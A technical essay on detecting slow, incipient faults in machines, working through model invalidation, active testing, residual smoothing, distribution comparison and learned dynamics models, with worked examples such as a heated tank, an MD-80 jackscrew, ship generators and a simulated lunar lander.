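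Measurement error limits how accurately a wear rate can be estimated. Over 2,000 hours, normal wear adds about 0.002 inch, far less than the difference between the two readings of September 1997. Wear at the accident nut's average rate would add 0.024 inch, which should be detectable despite an error of that size but could still be hidden by an error of 0.030 inch. Averaging several checks would help detect gradual changes, but the average would respond late if wear suddenly sped up. Rate monitoring therefore still needs frequent checks and a better measurement method. After the crash, Sandia National Laboratories began testing X-ray and ultrasonic methods with FAA funding.

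Some of the NTSB's recommendations were already in force by then. An FAA directive of July 2000 had kept the 2,000-hour interval and required airlines to report the results of their end-play checks. It is unclear whether the FAA later required airlines to calculate and analyse a wear rate for each aircraft.

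## When can a slow fault be told apart from model error at all?

More frequent and more accurate checks would probably have caught the worn jackscrew on Flight 261. In other cases, better measurement of the same quantities doesn't help. If a healthy system within its allowed uncertainty could have produced the same data as a faulty one, no test on those data can separate the fault from model error, because a test's result depends only on the data and would be the same for both systems.

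Knowing how common each cause is doesn't remove this limit. Suppose one heated tank in ten loses 0.5% less heat than its model assumes, and one in a thousand has a thermometer that reads 0.5% high. As before, the two causes give the same residual. The operator can reasonably favor the heat loss at odds of 100 to 1, but those odds come from how common the two causes are, and reading the thermometer doesn't change them.

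The same ambiguity appears in the mathematics of much more complicated machines. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) includes a theorem that the change a fault makes to a feedback loop can be written as uncertainty in the model of the machine. Garcia, Salguero and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems*, give a concrete example, a simulated robot arm whose friction is the sum of three terms:

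friction = model's value + model error + extra friction from a fault

As with the tank, only the sum affects what the sensors measure.

To tell a slow fault from model error, an engineer needs more information, such as how quickly model error can change, how the fault affects some other measurement, or how a healthy and a faulty machine would each respond to a deliberate test.

### Could the healthy model have produced these data?

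Model invalidation is a direct way to apply the limit. Engineers first used it to reject poor models before designing controllers around them. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harirchi and Ozay, 2017) uses it to find faults. The paper's monitor checks whether any combination of starting state, noise sequence and model error, each within its stated bounds, would let the healthy model reproduce the recorded inputs and outputs. If no combination does, the data have invalidated the model and the monitor raises an alarm.

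The search is a mixed-integer linear program. It looks for numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions, and some of those numbers represent yes-or-no choices, such as whether a pump is on. The monitor doesn't need a description of the fault. It never gives a false alarm as long as the bounds hold, and it flags every record that the healthy model could not have produced. Some earlier methods replaced the exact set of healthy records with a larger, simpler one, which also avoided false alarms but missed some faults that this monitor catches.

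*Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) describes a version that works with the model's parameters. Each measurement rules out some parameter values, and the monitor raises an alarm when the latest measurement fits none of the remaining ones. Suppose the tank's heat loss is between 49 and 51 watts per degree and the thermometer noise is at most 0.2 °C. At 2,000 watts, a reading of 60.0 °C narrows the heat loss to between 49.75 and 50.25. A later reading of 60.5 °C would require a value between 49.14 and 49.63. No value fits both readings, so the monitor raises an alarm at a residual of 0.5 °C, half the old threshold of 1.0 °C.

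The improvement depends entirely on assuming that a healthy tank's heat loss never changes. If a change in the weather lowered that loss by 1%, the same alarm would be false. The operator also can't tell from the alarm whether the thermometer or the insulation has changed.

An engineer who also has a model of the fault can work out in advance how much data the monitor needs. Harirchi and Ozay call a fault T-detectable if no record of T samples could come from both the healthy and the faulty model. They find the smallest T by starting at one sample and adding one at a time until no such record exists. A permanent fault then causes an alarm within T samples, even with the least favourable noise and model error, and the monitor only has to examine the latest T samples.

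For some faults, no such T exists. For example, a constant fault in the imaginary sensor can stay hidden however long the record is if the fault is smaller than twice the bound on the sensor's model error.

Showing that no T exists can be hard. For two simple linear models with n state variables and no inputs, noise or uncertainty, Harirchi and Ozay prove that if records of 2n + 1 samples don't separate the models, longer records won't either. They give no comparable limit for models with uncertainty.

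An incipient fault looks almost exactly like no fault when its size is near zero, so the engineer also has to choose the smallest fault that must not go unnoticed and calculate T for that size. The guaranteed delay is then the time the fault takes to grow to that size, plus T samples. If T is only a few samples, the fault hardly grows within the window, so the monitor detects it by its size and doesn't use the trend.

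These guarantees all depend on how much model error the engineer allows. *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (2025) describes two ways to choose that allowance from data. The optimistic method takes the smallest uncertainty that can explain the data, and the pessimistic method covers every uncertainty consistent with the data. The optimistic method is less likely to miss a fault but more likely to cause false alarms later.

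*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) then adjusts the allowed uncertainty as new data arrive, and can leave the model's equations unchanged. This suits a model that has to cover everything a healthy machine does. But if the new data come from a machine that has begun to wear, the update adds the wear to the allowance, much as a rolling baseline would.

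### How fast can model error change?

Suppose the imaginary sensor's model error is constant but unknown. Apart from noise, the residual then stays level if the sensor is healthy and climbs if it is drifting. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) models a bias as a quantity with zero rate of change and a drift as one with a constant rate of change. A slope test checks whether that rate is zero.

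The delay follows from the earlier calculation for noise alone. There, the evidence after T days was s²/(2σ²) times the sum of the squared drift days, about T³/3. Now the test also has to fit the unknown constant, which absorbs the average of the ramp. Only deviations from the average count, and their squares add up to about T³/12. Setting the evidence equal to h gives

T = (24hσ²/s²)^(1/3)

With a drift of 0.1% a month, daily readings, noise of 0.5% and h = 5, this is about 139 days, compared with 88 when the model error was known to be zero. By then the drift has reached 0.46%. The result would be the same for a constant model error of any size, even 10%.

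The 139-day delay applies when the record begins at the same time as the fault. With a year of healthy readings before the fault, the constant is already fairly well known and the delay falls to about 93 days. A regular seasonal error lengthens the delay, because the rising part of a yearly wave looks like a ramp over a few months. If the error is a yearly sine wave of unknown height and timing, on top of the unknown constant, the same calculation gives a delay of about 285 days without earlier healthy data.

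These figures all assume that the engineer knows the shape of the healthy error. If it can drift as fast as the fault, the trend alone settles nothing until the total leaves the band. In fact, half as fast is enough. Ignore the noise and compare two sensors over 20 months:

| | Model error | Fault | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy sensor | rises from 0 to +1% | none | rises from 0 to +1% |
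| Drifting sensor | falls from 0 to −1% | grows from 0 to 2% | rises from 0 to +1% |

In both cases the model error changes by 0.05% a month, half the fault's drift rate, and the residuals are identical every day. If the engineer can show that model error always changes more slowly than 0.05% a month, the drifting sensor's residual must rise faster than any healthy sensor's could, and its slope is again evidence of a fault. Establishing that limit is difficult because it requires healthy data covering at least as much time as the fault takes to develop.

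### A different signature, or another sensor

A fault may leave traces that model error doesn't. The nuclear plants used this when they looked for changes in process noise as a sign of an oil leak. Garcia and colleagues' equations for the robot arm offer another example. A weak motor adds a term to the power residual proportional to

speed × commanded torque

while extra friction adds

speed × friction torque

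Lifting a heavy load slowly makes the first term large compared with the second, and moving an unloaded arm quickly does the opposite, so varied movements can separate the two faults. Both terms disappear when the arm stands still. However, no movement separates a friction fault from a friction error of the same form in the model. Garcia and colleagues kept the model error fixed in their simulations, so a classifier could learn it. Their results don't show what would happen if the error changed during use.

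When a slow fault and model error have the same signature, an independent measurement can help, as the second thermometer did for the tank, but the extra sensor has to be trustworthy. An abstract in *Sample records for fault detection method*, a collection on the US government site Science.gov, describes monitors that run a separate filter for each pattern of failures. These monitors cannot identify simultaneous actuator and sensor faults if every sensor has a bias.

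Harirchi and Ozay's simulation of a building shows how much the choice of sensors can matter. Two pumps send water at 18 °C past two concrete slabs, which warm four rooms. The surrounding air is at 10 °C, give or take 0.5 °C, and this variation is the model uncertainty. The system has six temperatures, one for each room and slab. Measurements arrive every five minutes, each with an error of at most 0.05 °C. The monitor has no data on which pumps are on, so it has to check every combination.

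In the simulated fault, a valve on the second pump sticks halfway, which halves the heat flow between the water and the second slab. Harirchi and Ozay call the fault incipient because the temperatures stay within a reasonable range, but it appears suddenly at full size.

With all six temperatures, the calculation gives T = 8, so the monitor is guaranteed to find the fault within eight samples, or 40 minutes. In the test, the building is healthy for 50 samples and the valve sticks at sample 51. The alarm comes at sample 53, well before the guaranteed limit, because the noise and air temperature were not at their worst-case values.

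They then calculated T for five sets of sensors. Their figure for the full set is 6 here rather than 8, and they don't explain the difference.

| Measured temperatures | T with no noise or uncertainty | T with both |
|---|---|---|
| Both slabs and all four rooms | 1 | 6 |
| Second slab and all four rooms | 1 | 6 |
| All four rooms only | 2 | more than 100 |
| Both slabs and rooms 1 and 2 | 2 | 6 |
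| Second slab and rooms 1 and 3 | 2 | 7 |

With a perfect model and perfect sensors, two samples from the four room thermometers would be enough to detect the fault. More than 100 samples, or over eight hours of data, are needed with realistic errors, and the calculation doesn't show whether any record would be long enough. Three sensors, including one for the second slab, need only seven samples because the altered heat flow reaches the slab directly. Its effect on the rooms is later and weaker, and a small change in air temperature could explain it. A healthy pump that switches on and off might also look like a half-open valve, since the concrete smooths out the difference before it reaches the rooms.

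### When the fault has no effect yet

Harirchi and Ozay also tried a valve that closes normally but opens only halfway. While the second pump is off, a building with this fault behaves exactly like a healthy one. The pump could stay off forever, so the fault is not T-detectable for any T.

Their solution is to weaken the guarantee. A fault is weakly detectable if the guarantee covers only records in which a stated event happens, here the second pump running for one sample. With that condition, T is again 8. In the test, the second pump is off for 30 samples and the monitor raises no alarm. The pump runs at sample 31, and the first alarm follows immediately. The pump then stays off for nine samples, and from sample 41 it may run at any time. The monitor reports the fault at every sample after 43.

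Harirchi and Ozay suggest that a fault that never produces abnormal data might not matter much in operation. This is reasonable for a room heater, but less so for equipment that has to work in an emergency. A leaking pressure transmitter might not produce abnormal data until an accident happens, and the monitor is supposed to find the fault before then.

### Testing the machine on purpose

The alternative is to switch the second pump on for five minutes and observe the response. Engineers call this active fault detection, and the extra input an auxiliary signal. *Geometry of Distance Protection* (2025), which deals with relays that protect power lines, describes the signal's purpose as ensuring that only the correct model appears true. Tabatabaeipour (2013), in *Active fault detection and isolation of discrete-time linear time-varying systems*, recommends active detection for faults that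 normal operation hides, either because the inputs vary too little or because a controller compensates for the faults. The end-play check on the MD-80 was a mechanical version of the same idea.

Nikoukhah, Campbell and Drake (2010), in *An active approach for detection of incipient faults*, apply auxiliary signals to slow faults. They model the fault as a small drift in one of the system's parameters, then look for the signal that best separates the drifted model from the healthy one as the drift approaches zero. The software library *ZETA* (2025) includes a tool for a related problem. Given several possible linear models, the tool calculates an input sequence after which their possible outputs no longer overlap.

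The choice of input can greatly affect how quickly a fault is detected. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) tries 196 constant inputs on one system with one fault. Some reveal the fault in one step, while others need 42 steps or more.

Daniels, Teutsch and colleagues (2025), in *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults*, build the test into the controller itself. At each step the controller keeps a set of all the parameter values that fit the data so far. It chooses inputs that both follow the target and are likely to shrink this set, and gives less weight to the second aim as the set gets smaller. They compare it with two other controllers in 120 simulated runs of a system with two state variables, which behave like a position and a speed. A mild fault is present for the first ten steps:

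| Controller | Mild fault detected | Average steps to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Passive monitoring only | 84.2% | 5.92 |
| Adapts its model and has to keep its inputs varied | 44.2% | 6.34 |
| Chooses inputs to shrink the set | 99.2% | 3.92 |

The averages include only runs in which the controller found the fault. The middle row suggests that varied inputs are not enough unless they target what is uncertain. Passive monitoring found a second, more severe fault slightly faster than the new method did, in 1.03 steps against 1.33, because the fault itself disturbed the system enough to be noticed.

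A test input can expose the mild fault if it drives the speed high enough. In the healthy system, the position changes at each step by 1.00 times the speed, plus the effect of the input and a disturbance of at most 0.01. The fault reduces the factor of 1.00 to 0.99. At a speed of 0.1, this shifts the position by only 0.001 per step, which the disturbance easily hides. At a speed above 2, the shift is more than 0.02, twice the disturbance bound, so the fault is certain to be detected in one step.

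Detecting a fault half as large takes twice the speed. The system's limits allow a speed of at most 5, so no permitted test can guarantee detection of a fault that changes the coefficient by 0.004 or less. Random disturbances would often reveal such a fault sooner, but not in the worst case. Even under active testing, an incipient fault therefore has to grow past a minimum size before detection is guaranteed, and the test that finds it earliest pushes the machine closest to its limits.

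Each test also disrupts the system. Daniels and colleagues' controller made the largest inputs of the three just after each fault appeared. It keeps the system within its safety limits only if the disturbance and the altered parameters stay within the assumed bounds. If the data show otherwise, they say the system should be shut down immediately. In their simulations, the faults appear suddenly and then stay fixed. A fault that develops over months would need repeated tests, and the operator would have to weigh the total disruption against the benefit of an earlier alarm.

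Sometimes a test can separate two explanations only if the operator also knows another property of the system accurately. Steady running can't distinguish the tank whose thermometer reads 0.5% high from the one with 0.5% lower heat loss, but their readings differ during warm-up because lower heat loss makes the water approach its final temperature more slowly. If the operator lets the tank cool to room temperature and then applies 2,000 watts, the two readings differ by at most 0.07 °C during warm-up. That is about a third of the 0.2 °C noise limit, so the operator would have to average many readings or repeat the test. The operator would also need to know the amount of water accurately. If the tank holds 0.5% less water than the model assumes and its heat loss is also 0.5% lower, its warm-up curve is identical to the one recorded by the faulty thermometer.

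## Which methods catch slow faults earlier, and by how much?

Operators can't always run deliberate tests, so most methods for slow faults try to extract more information from ordinary readings. In a test on data from a ship's generators, smoothing the residual cut the average detection delay for one temperature by more than 60%, but it also gave many more false alarms. In a test on a building's cooling system, using a separate model for each operating condition cut the delay by about three-quarters, but the test had no healthy data on which to count false alarms.

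### Learning the fault while the machine runs

*Incipient fault diagnosis of dynamical systems using online approximators* (Demetriou and Polycarpou, 1998) adds an adjustable function, such as a neural network, to the model of the machine. Its output starts at zero. When the machine begins to depart from the model, the function adjusts until it accounts for the difference, and its output becomes an estimate of the fault.

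Thumati and Sarangapani (2007), in *An Online Approximator-Based Fault Detection Framework for Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems*, give a version for sampled data. With the known physics written as g, the model error as η and the growing fault as β·φ, it is:

- machine: x(k+1) = g(x, u) + η(x, u) + β(k − k₀)·φ(x, u)
- estimator: x̂(k+1) = g(x, u) + φ̂(x, u; θ) + A·(x̂(k) − x(k))
- learning rule: θ(k+1) = θ(k) + α·Z·D[e(k+1)]

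Here k₀ is the sample at which the fault begins, e = x − x̂ is the estimation error, and φ̂ is the adjustable function, with parameters θ. Z describes how φ̂ responds to a small change in each parameter, and α sets the speed of learning. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what drives the error:

e(k+1) = A·e(k) + η + β·φ − φ̂

Without the dead zone D, φ̂ would learn the model error as readily as the fault. D replaces any error of size at most ε with zero, so φ̂ does not learn from it, and passes larger errors on unchanged. The monitor reports a fault as soon as φ̂ becomes nonzero.

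The width of the dead zone follows from the bound on the model error. In a machine with one state, A = 0.9 and a model error of at most 0.01 per step, each step's error shrinks by a tenth at every later step. The total can therefore reach 0.01 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.1, so ε has to be 0.1. Thumati and Sarangapani point out that this isn't overcautious, since a model error that stays at its bound produces an estimation error that large.

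### What the dead zone costs

Suppose the fault adds 0.005 per step in the same machine. On its own, it moves the estimation error to 0.05, half the width of the dead zone, so the monitor never learns anything about it. The monitor is certain to detect a fault only above 0.02 per step, twice the bound on the model error, as with an ordinary threshold. Changing A doesn't help, because the dead zone and the effect of the fault shrink in the same proportion. With A = 0.5, for example, the dead zone shrinks to 0.02 and the effect of the fault to 0.01.

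A fault that grows by 0.0001 per day therefore takes up to 200 days to cause an alarm, or 100 if the model error is zero. A plain threshold of ε on the same estimation error would give its first alarm at the same time, because φ̂ stays at zero until then. So learning φ̂ doesn't change the detection delay, but after the alarm the shape of φ̂ can help engineers work out what has gone wrong.

Even then, the dead zone distorts the estimate. Learning stops when the error falls back to 0.1, which happens when φ̂ equals the fault plus the model error minus 0.01. A fault of 0.03 could therefore appear as anything from 0.01 to 0.03. Thumati and Sarangapani propose a second learning rule that continually pulls the parameters back towards zero. This keeps them bounded without requiring varied inputs, but tends to make the fault look even smaller.

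The scheme does have an advantage under feedback control. Thumati and Sarangapani argue that, because the fault can depend on the input u, the monitor still works when a controller hides a small fault from the output, just as the commanded power revealed the heated tank's weak heater. But every state has to be measurable, which they call a critical and limiting assumption.

The paper's simulation is a weak test for slow faults. A varying force pushes a mass on a spring with a damper, and the spring starts to stiffen after 10 seconds. The estimation error jumps when the fault begins, and a network with ten neurons then learns the fault reasonably well. In the equations, the estimator uses exactly the same mass, damping and stiffness as the simulated machine, and there is no measurement noise, so the dead zone had no model error or noise to guard against. The paper reports neither a detection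 delay nor a false-alarm rate.

Polycarpou and Trunov (2000), in *Learning approach to nonlinear fault diagnosis*, later analysed which faults such monitors can detect and how long detection takes. Keliris, Polycarpou and Parisini, in *An Integrated Learning and Filtering Approach for Fault Diagnosis*, tighten the threshold by applying the learning to the model error as well and by filtering the noise. If learning cut the bound in the example from 0.01 to 0.004, detection would be certain at 0.008 per step instead of 0.02, and the worst-case delay would fall from 200 days to 80. However, the monitor has to learn the model error while the machine is healthy, or it will learn the wear as well.

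### Smoothing the residual

Another approach is to accumulate small deviations that are individually too weak to cause an alarm. A common method is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which updates a smoothed residual z at each reading:

z(t) = λ · r(t) + (1 − λ) · z(t − 1)

A smaller λ gives more weight to past readings. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, smoothing multiplies its standard deviation by √(λ/(2 − λ)), which is one-third for λ = 0.2. A slow ramp passes through almost unchanged, delayed by only (1 − λ)/λ readings. The table applies this to the imaginary sensor with 0.5% noise and a drift of 0.1% of range a month. Each limit is three standard deviations of the residual that the monitor checks.

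| | Limit | Day on which the average residual reaches it | Drift by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1.50% | 450 | 1.50% |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.50% | 154 | 0.51% |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.24% | 91 | 0.30% |

The result in the last row is close to the likelihood-ratio detector's 88 days and takes much less computation. Smoothing also causes fewer separate false alarms in this case, because the smoothed residual is outside its limits for the same share of the time as the raw one, 0.27%, but stays outside longer each time.

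But like the likelihood-ratio detector, the smoothed monitor reacts to model error. A shift of 0.3% of range that lasted a few months would hardly affect the unsmoothed monitor, but would keep the heavily smoothed residual above its 0.24% limit for most of that time.

### The ship's generators

Mendoza and colleagues used this kind of smoothing on the diesel generators of the Colombian training ship. They chose λ = 0.2 and limits of three standard deviations, and required the smoothed residual to stay outside those limits for three consecutive readings. The delays below are counted in the crew's hourly rounds of readings.

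To test the detector, they took stretches of healthy data and added artificial faults at five levels of severity. Some grew gradually and others were jumps, changes in scale or short spikes. They compared it with several alternatives, including a fixed threshold on the raw residual and an isolation forest, an algorithm that looks for readings which a few random splits can separate from the rest. Averaged over the five levels, the results were:

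| Temperature | Detector | Faults found | Delay (rounds) | False alarms before the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling water | Fixed threshold | 100% | 153 | 0.3 |
| | Isolation forest | 100% | 88 | 1.0 |
| | Smoothing | 100% | 57 | 11.3 |
| Lubricating oil | Fixed threshold | 50% | 331 | 0.7 |
| | Isolation forest | 85% | 193 | 1.4 |
| | Smoothing | 100% | 127 | 9.9 |
| Exhaust gas | Fixed threshold | 15% | 234 | 0.05 |
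| | Isolation forest | 60% | 155 | 0.6 |
| | Smoothing | 95% | 169 | 5.8 |

For cooling water, smoothing detected the fault 96 rounds earlier, or four days of continuous running, but caused almost 40 times as many false alarms before the fault. For exhaust gas, it caused more than 100 times as many. Any detector can catch faults earlier if more false alarms are allowed, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from smoothing itself. The isolation forest may be the better choice for cooling water, since it detected the fault 65 rounds earlier with about a tenth as many false alarms as smoothing.

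Mendoza and colleagues also tried stricter settings. With slightly wider limits and four consecutive readings instead of three, false alarms for cooling water fell from 11.3 to 6.8, while the delay rose only from 57 to 63 rounds. This suggests that smoothing would still catch the fault earlier at equal false-alarm rates, though by a smaller margin. But 6.8 is still more than 20 times the fixed threshold's 0.3, and none of the reported settings comes close to 0.3.

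Requiring every detector to exceed its limits three times in a row also favoured smoothing. If a fault shifts the mean of the raw residual exactly to its limit, about half of the readings exceed the limit, and with independent noise any given three in a row all exceed it only about one time in eight. Smoothed residuals change slowly, so once one is outside the limits, the next few usually are too. A fixed threshold that needed only one reading would have found more faults but raised more false alarms.

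One of the alternatives, the sliding z-score, compares each residual with the average and spread of recent ones. This is a simple form of detrending, which subtracts a slowly moving estimate of what is normal. The sliding z-score found only 7.5% of the exhaust faults and 22.5% of each of the other two kinds, as one would expect when the baseline moves with the data.

The false alarms don't seem to come from a lasting offset in the model. For exhaust temperature, the root-mean-square error on later healthy data and the standard deviation of the residual are both 9.088 °C, so the average residual must be close to zero. More likely, the residual rose and fell over shorter periods. The healthy records cover parts of four years, so they contain some harmless variation. But Mendoza and colleagues had removed implausible entries and replaced readings that looked inconsistent with the others, so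 raw logs could well produce more false alarms.

The paper presents the simulated faults as a check on the detector's sensitivity, not as a substitute for validation on real faults. The ship's maintenance records weren't precise enough to match real faults to the hourly readings. The averages mix gradual faults with sudden ones, so they don't show the detection delay for any particular drift rate.

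### Comparing whole distributions

Smoothing responds mainly to a change in the average residual, but a fault can also change its spread or make it lopsided. The leaking pressure transmitters in nuclear plants did both. Svärd, Nyberg and colleagues, in *A Data-Driven and Probabilistic Approach to Residual Evaluation for Fault Diagnosis*, therefore compare the whole distribution of recent residuals with what is normal for a healthy machine:

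1. Sort the last N residuals into m bins and calculate the share in each.
2. From healthy data, take a library of distributions for different operating conditions.
3. Find the mixture of these that comes closest to the recent shares. If an engine spent 30 seconds in one condition and 70 in another, the mixture would be 30% of the first and 70% of the second.
4. Raise an alarm if the recent residuals are much more probable under their own shares than under the mixture.

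The logarithm of the ratio in the last step equals N times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

divergence = sum over the bins of p · log(p/q)

where p is the recent share in a bin and q the mixture's share. It is zero if the two distributions match. For a shift of size f in Gaussian noise it equals f²/(2σ²) per reading, exactly the evidence per reading in the earlier delay formulas.

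For a plain shift, then, comparing distributions adds no evidence and delays detection. A histogram of healthy residuals never matches its reference exactly, and the chance differences grow with the number of bins. With 20 bins, a single reference and one false alarm per thousand tests, a standard approximation puts the threshold on the logarithm at about 22, and chance alone contributes 9.5 of that on average. A test of the mean alone has a threshold of 5.4, with 0.5 from chance. Detecting a shift of 0.29% in the imaginary sensor would take about 74 readings with the histogram, compared with 29 for the test of the mean.

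The method is worth using despite this drawback when a fault doesn't change the mean. If a fault halves the sensor's noise, for example, the divergence is about 0.32 per reading, and the test reaches its threshold after about 40 readings. A test of the mean would never detect this fault.

Svärd and colleagues tested their method on measurements from the air and exhaust system of a Scania truck engine, where the healthy residual varies a lot with driving conditions. They report that it reliably detects small faults that constant thresholds miss. They also argue that choosing the mixture by least squares instead of maximum likelihood makes the test more powerful. This is true at a given threshold, because the ratio can only increase. But the ratio also increases for healthy data, whose histogram almost never fits the library perfectly, so the false-alarm rate rises too. Showing a real gain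 would require resetting the threshold so that both versions have the same false-alarm rate.

### A separate model for each operating condition

*Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (Liu and Liu, 2019) also starts from the fact that normal behaviour depends on operating conditions. Its method builds on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main ways in which sensor readings vary together, and then measures how far each new reading is from the usual pattern.

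Liu and Liu used one-minute data on four water temperatures and two flow rates from a large air-conditioning system in Singapore. They divided the healthy data into three operating conditions, based on the equipment in use, the season and whether people were at work, and fitted a model to each. A single model would have wide limits because it would have to cover every combination of chillers and pumps. They assigned each new reading to the model it matched best.

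The slow fault was a drift that reached 2.5 °C, added to one temperature sensor over 1,032 samples from two days in November. The single PCA model exceeded its threshold from about sample 900, and the separate models exceeded theirs from about sample 220. If the drift was linear, the sensor was off by about 2.2 °C when the single model detected the fault and 0.5 °C when the separate models did. For a constant error of about 1 °C, the separate models flagged 98% of the samples and the single model flagged 7%.

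The test contained no healthy samples, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The published counts also leave some doubt about the first 220 samples of the drift. Of the 800 samples that matched the main model, 715 exceeded its threshold. If every one from sample 220 onwards did so, as the description suggests, up to 135 earlier ones could have exceeded it too, while the drift was still below about half a degree. A healthy sensor might also have caused some of those alarms.

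The choice of test days probably also helped the separate models. Almost all the matched samples came from the quietest condition, outside working hours with one chiller and two pumps. The limit on deviations from the usual pattern was 0.14 in that condition and 1.04 and 1.30 in the other two. These limits are squared quantities, so if all three models use the same scale, the allowed deviation was about a third as large in the quietest condition. On a busy working day, the separate models might have gained much less.

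A growing drift can also change which model is chosen. With the constant 1 °C error, 1,013 of the 1,032 samples matched the main model, but with the drift only 800 did. The samples came from the same two days in both cases, so the larger sensor error probably kept some of them from matching the main model.

Liu and Liu recommend one to two years of data from new equipment, because this should cover every operating condition and sensors usually fail later. Their test used only eight days of training data, from October and November, so it didn't include the slow but harmless changes that happen over a year, such as those in the rainy season.

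### Looking for slow components

Slow feature analysis finds slow changes by forming weighted sums of the sensor signals, scaling each to a variance of one, and selecting those that change least between readings. With this scaling, the average squared change between readings is 2 for independent noise and close to zero for a quantity that takes weeks to move. Separating the slow sums from the fast ones removes much of the noise that would hide a drift. But weather and normal ageing also cause slow changes, which end up in the same sums as the fault. Someone still has to decide how much each sum can change before it counts as abnormal.

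Canonical variate dissimilarity analysis uses healthy data to find the combinations of past readings that best predict combinations of future ones, then monitors the mismatch between prediction and outcome. This suits faults that change how a machine responds, such as a sticking valve. It is less suited to a constant sensor offset, because the offset also enters the past readings. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.9, the prediction shifts by 90% of the offset. An offset of one standard deviation then shifts the mismatch by only 0.23 of the mismatch's own standard deviation, so detecting it takes many readings.

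A common test is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant whose standard faults include a slow drift in reaction kinetics (the speed of the reactions). This drift is a harder test than a ramp added to one sensor, because it affects temperatures, pressures and compositions together while the control loops counteract it. The benchmark gives every method the same fault, but detection delays are comparable only if the methods have equal false-alarm rates on healthy runs. Adding harmless ageing to those runs would also help, because a method can look very sensitive when nothing in the healthy plant drifts.

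### Choosing the false-alarm rate in advance

A designer can also fix the false-alarm rate first and calculate the threshold from it. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) does this with a group of neural networks trained on healthy data. The paper prioritizes a low false-alarm rate because its system finds the cause of a fault by ruling out explanations. A false alarm can rule out the true explanation, while a missed alarm leaves it on the list.

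Each network predicts a value and the variance of the noise around it. The average of these noise variances represents noise, and the variance of the predicted values across networks represents model uncertainty. The threshold is the square root of their sum, multiplied by a factor set by the permitted false-alarm rate, which is 3 for a rate of 0.27%. If the networks disagree too much, the monitor treats the conditions as unfamiliar and doesn't report whether there is a fault.

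Suppose the networks predict the heated tank's temperature with a noise variance of 0.04 and a spread of 0.01. These add up to 0.05, so the threshold is 3 · √0.05 = 0.67 °C, and it rises when the tank enters conditions with little data. Mohammadi and colleagues report consistent improvements on a range of diagnostic measures in simulated and industrial case studies.

The calculated false-alarm rate is right only if the prediction error averages zero. Suppose that, after training, the tank's heat loss falls by 1% because of a change that none of the inputs record. The water settles 0.4 °C higher, so every network's prediction is 0.4 °C too low. Their predictions still agree, so the monitor doesn't treat the conditions as unfamiliar and the threshold stays at 0.67 °C. With 0.2 °C of noise, about 9% of readings from the healthy tank now trigger an alarm, more than 30 times the rate the designer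 chose.

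## What do experiments show when a learned dynamics model meets gradual drift?

Experience with physical machines suggests three predictions for learned dynamics models. A monitor should detect a gradual change later than a sudden change of the same final size. A cautious threshold should lengthen the delay. And if the model keeps retraining on recent data, or the monitor uses a rolling baseline, a gradual change may never trigger an alarm.

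Most of the relevant tests come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each state to earn the most reward. The rule it learns is called a policy. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of AI models that run on robots, notes that short evaluations often underrepresent gradual degradation. Few experiments test a gradual fault, and only one of those below compares sudden and gradual versions of the same fault.

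### The same fault, sudden and gradual

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. At each step, a trained policy fires one of three engines or none, based on eight numbers that include the lander's position, speed and tilt. They fitted the detectors to 30 healthy flights of up to 500 steps, then recorded 20 flights for each of nine faults. Every fault began at step 166, which left 334 steps to detect it. They did not retrain the policy.

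In one fault, the simulator multiplies every change in the lander's state by a constant factor, as if its mass or engine power had suddenly changed. The gradual version raises the factor from 1 to its final value over 200 steps and then holds it there. The results for the sudden version match a factor of 2.2. The gradual version probably ends at the same factor, but the benchmark leaves that value to a configuration file, so this is not certain.

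An ensemble of learned dynamics models separated faulty from healthy flights better than any other detector in both versions. Each neural network in the ensemble predicts a distribution of possible next states from the current state and action. The detector samples from these distributions and uses the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest sample as its score. The fastest detector instead calculates statistics such as the average, spread and slope over a sliding window of recent readings and flags unusual combinations.

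Mittag and colleagues measure ranking accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a random score from the faulty flights is higher than a random score from the healthy flights over the same steps. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble: AUROC | 0.927 | 0.869 |
| Ensemble: healthy steps flagged if the threshold catches 95% of faulty steps | 17.0% | 48.7% |
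| Ensemble: average delay | 297 steps | 326 steps |
| Fastest detector: AUROC | 0.899 | 0.799 |
| Fastest detector: average delay | 27 steps | 81 steps |

Both detectors were slower and less accurate on the gradual fault, as predicted. But the lander has hardly any fault in the first steps of the ramp, which lowers any detector's accuracy. Mittag and colleagues also ran the sudden fault at smaller sizes, which helps to show whether slowness itself makes detection harder. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.608 at a factor of 1.15, 0.714 at 1.3, 0.826 at 1.6 and 0.882 at 1.9. If the ramp ended at 2.2 and each step were as easy to detect as a sudden fault of the same size, the AUROC averaged over all 334 steps would be about 0.84. The actual figure of 0.869 is slightly higher, so the weak early steps seem to explain the whole difference in accuracy.

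That makes sense for this detector, because it scores each step separately, so it doesn't benefit from the trend, and its models stay fixed, so it doesn't adapt to the trend either.

The delay of the fastest detector is also shorter than the noise-only formulas would suggest. If those formulas applied, a jump that takes 27 steps to detect would correspond to a 200-step ramp that takes

(3 · 200² · 27)^(1/3) ≈ 148 steps

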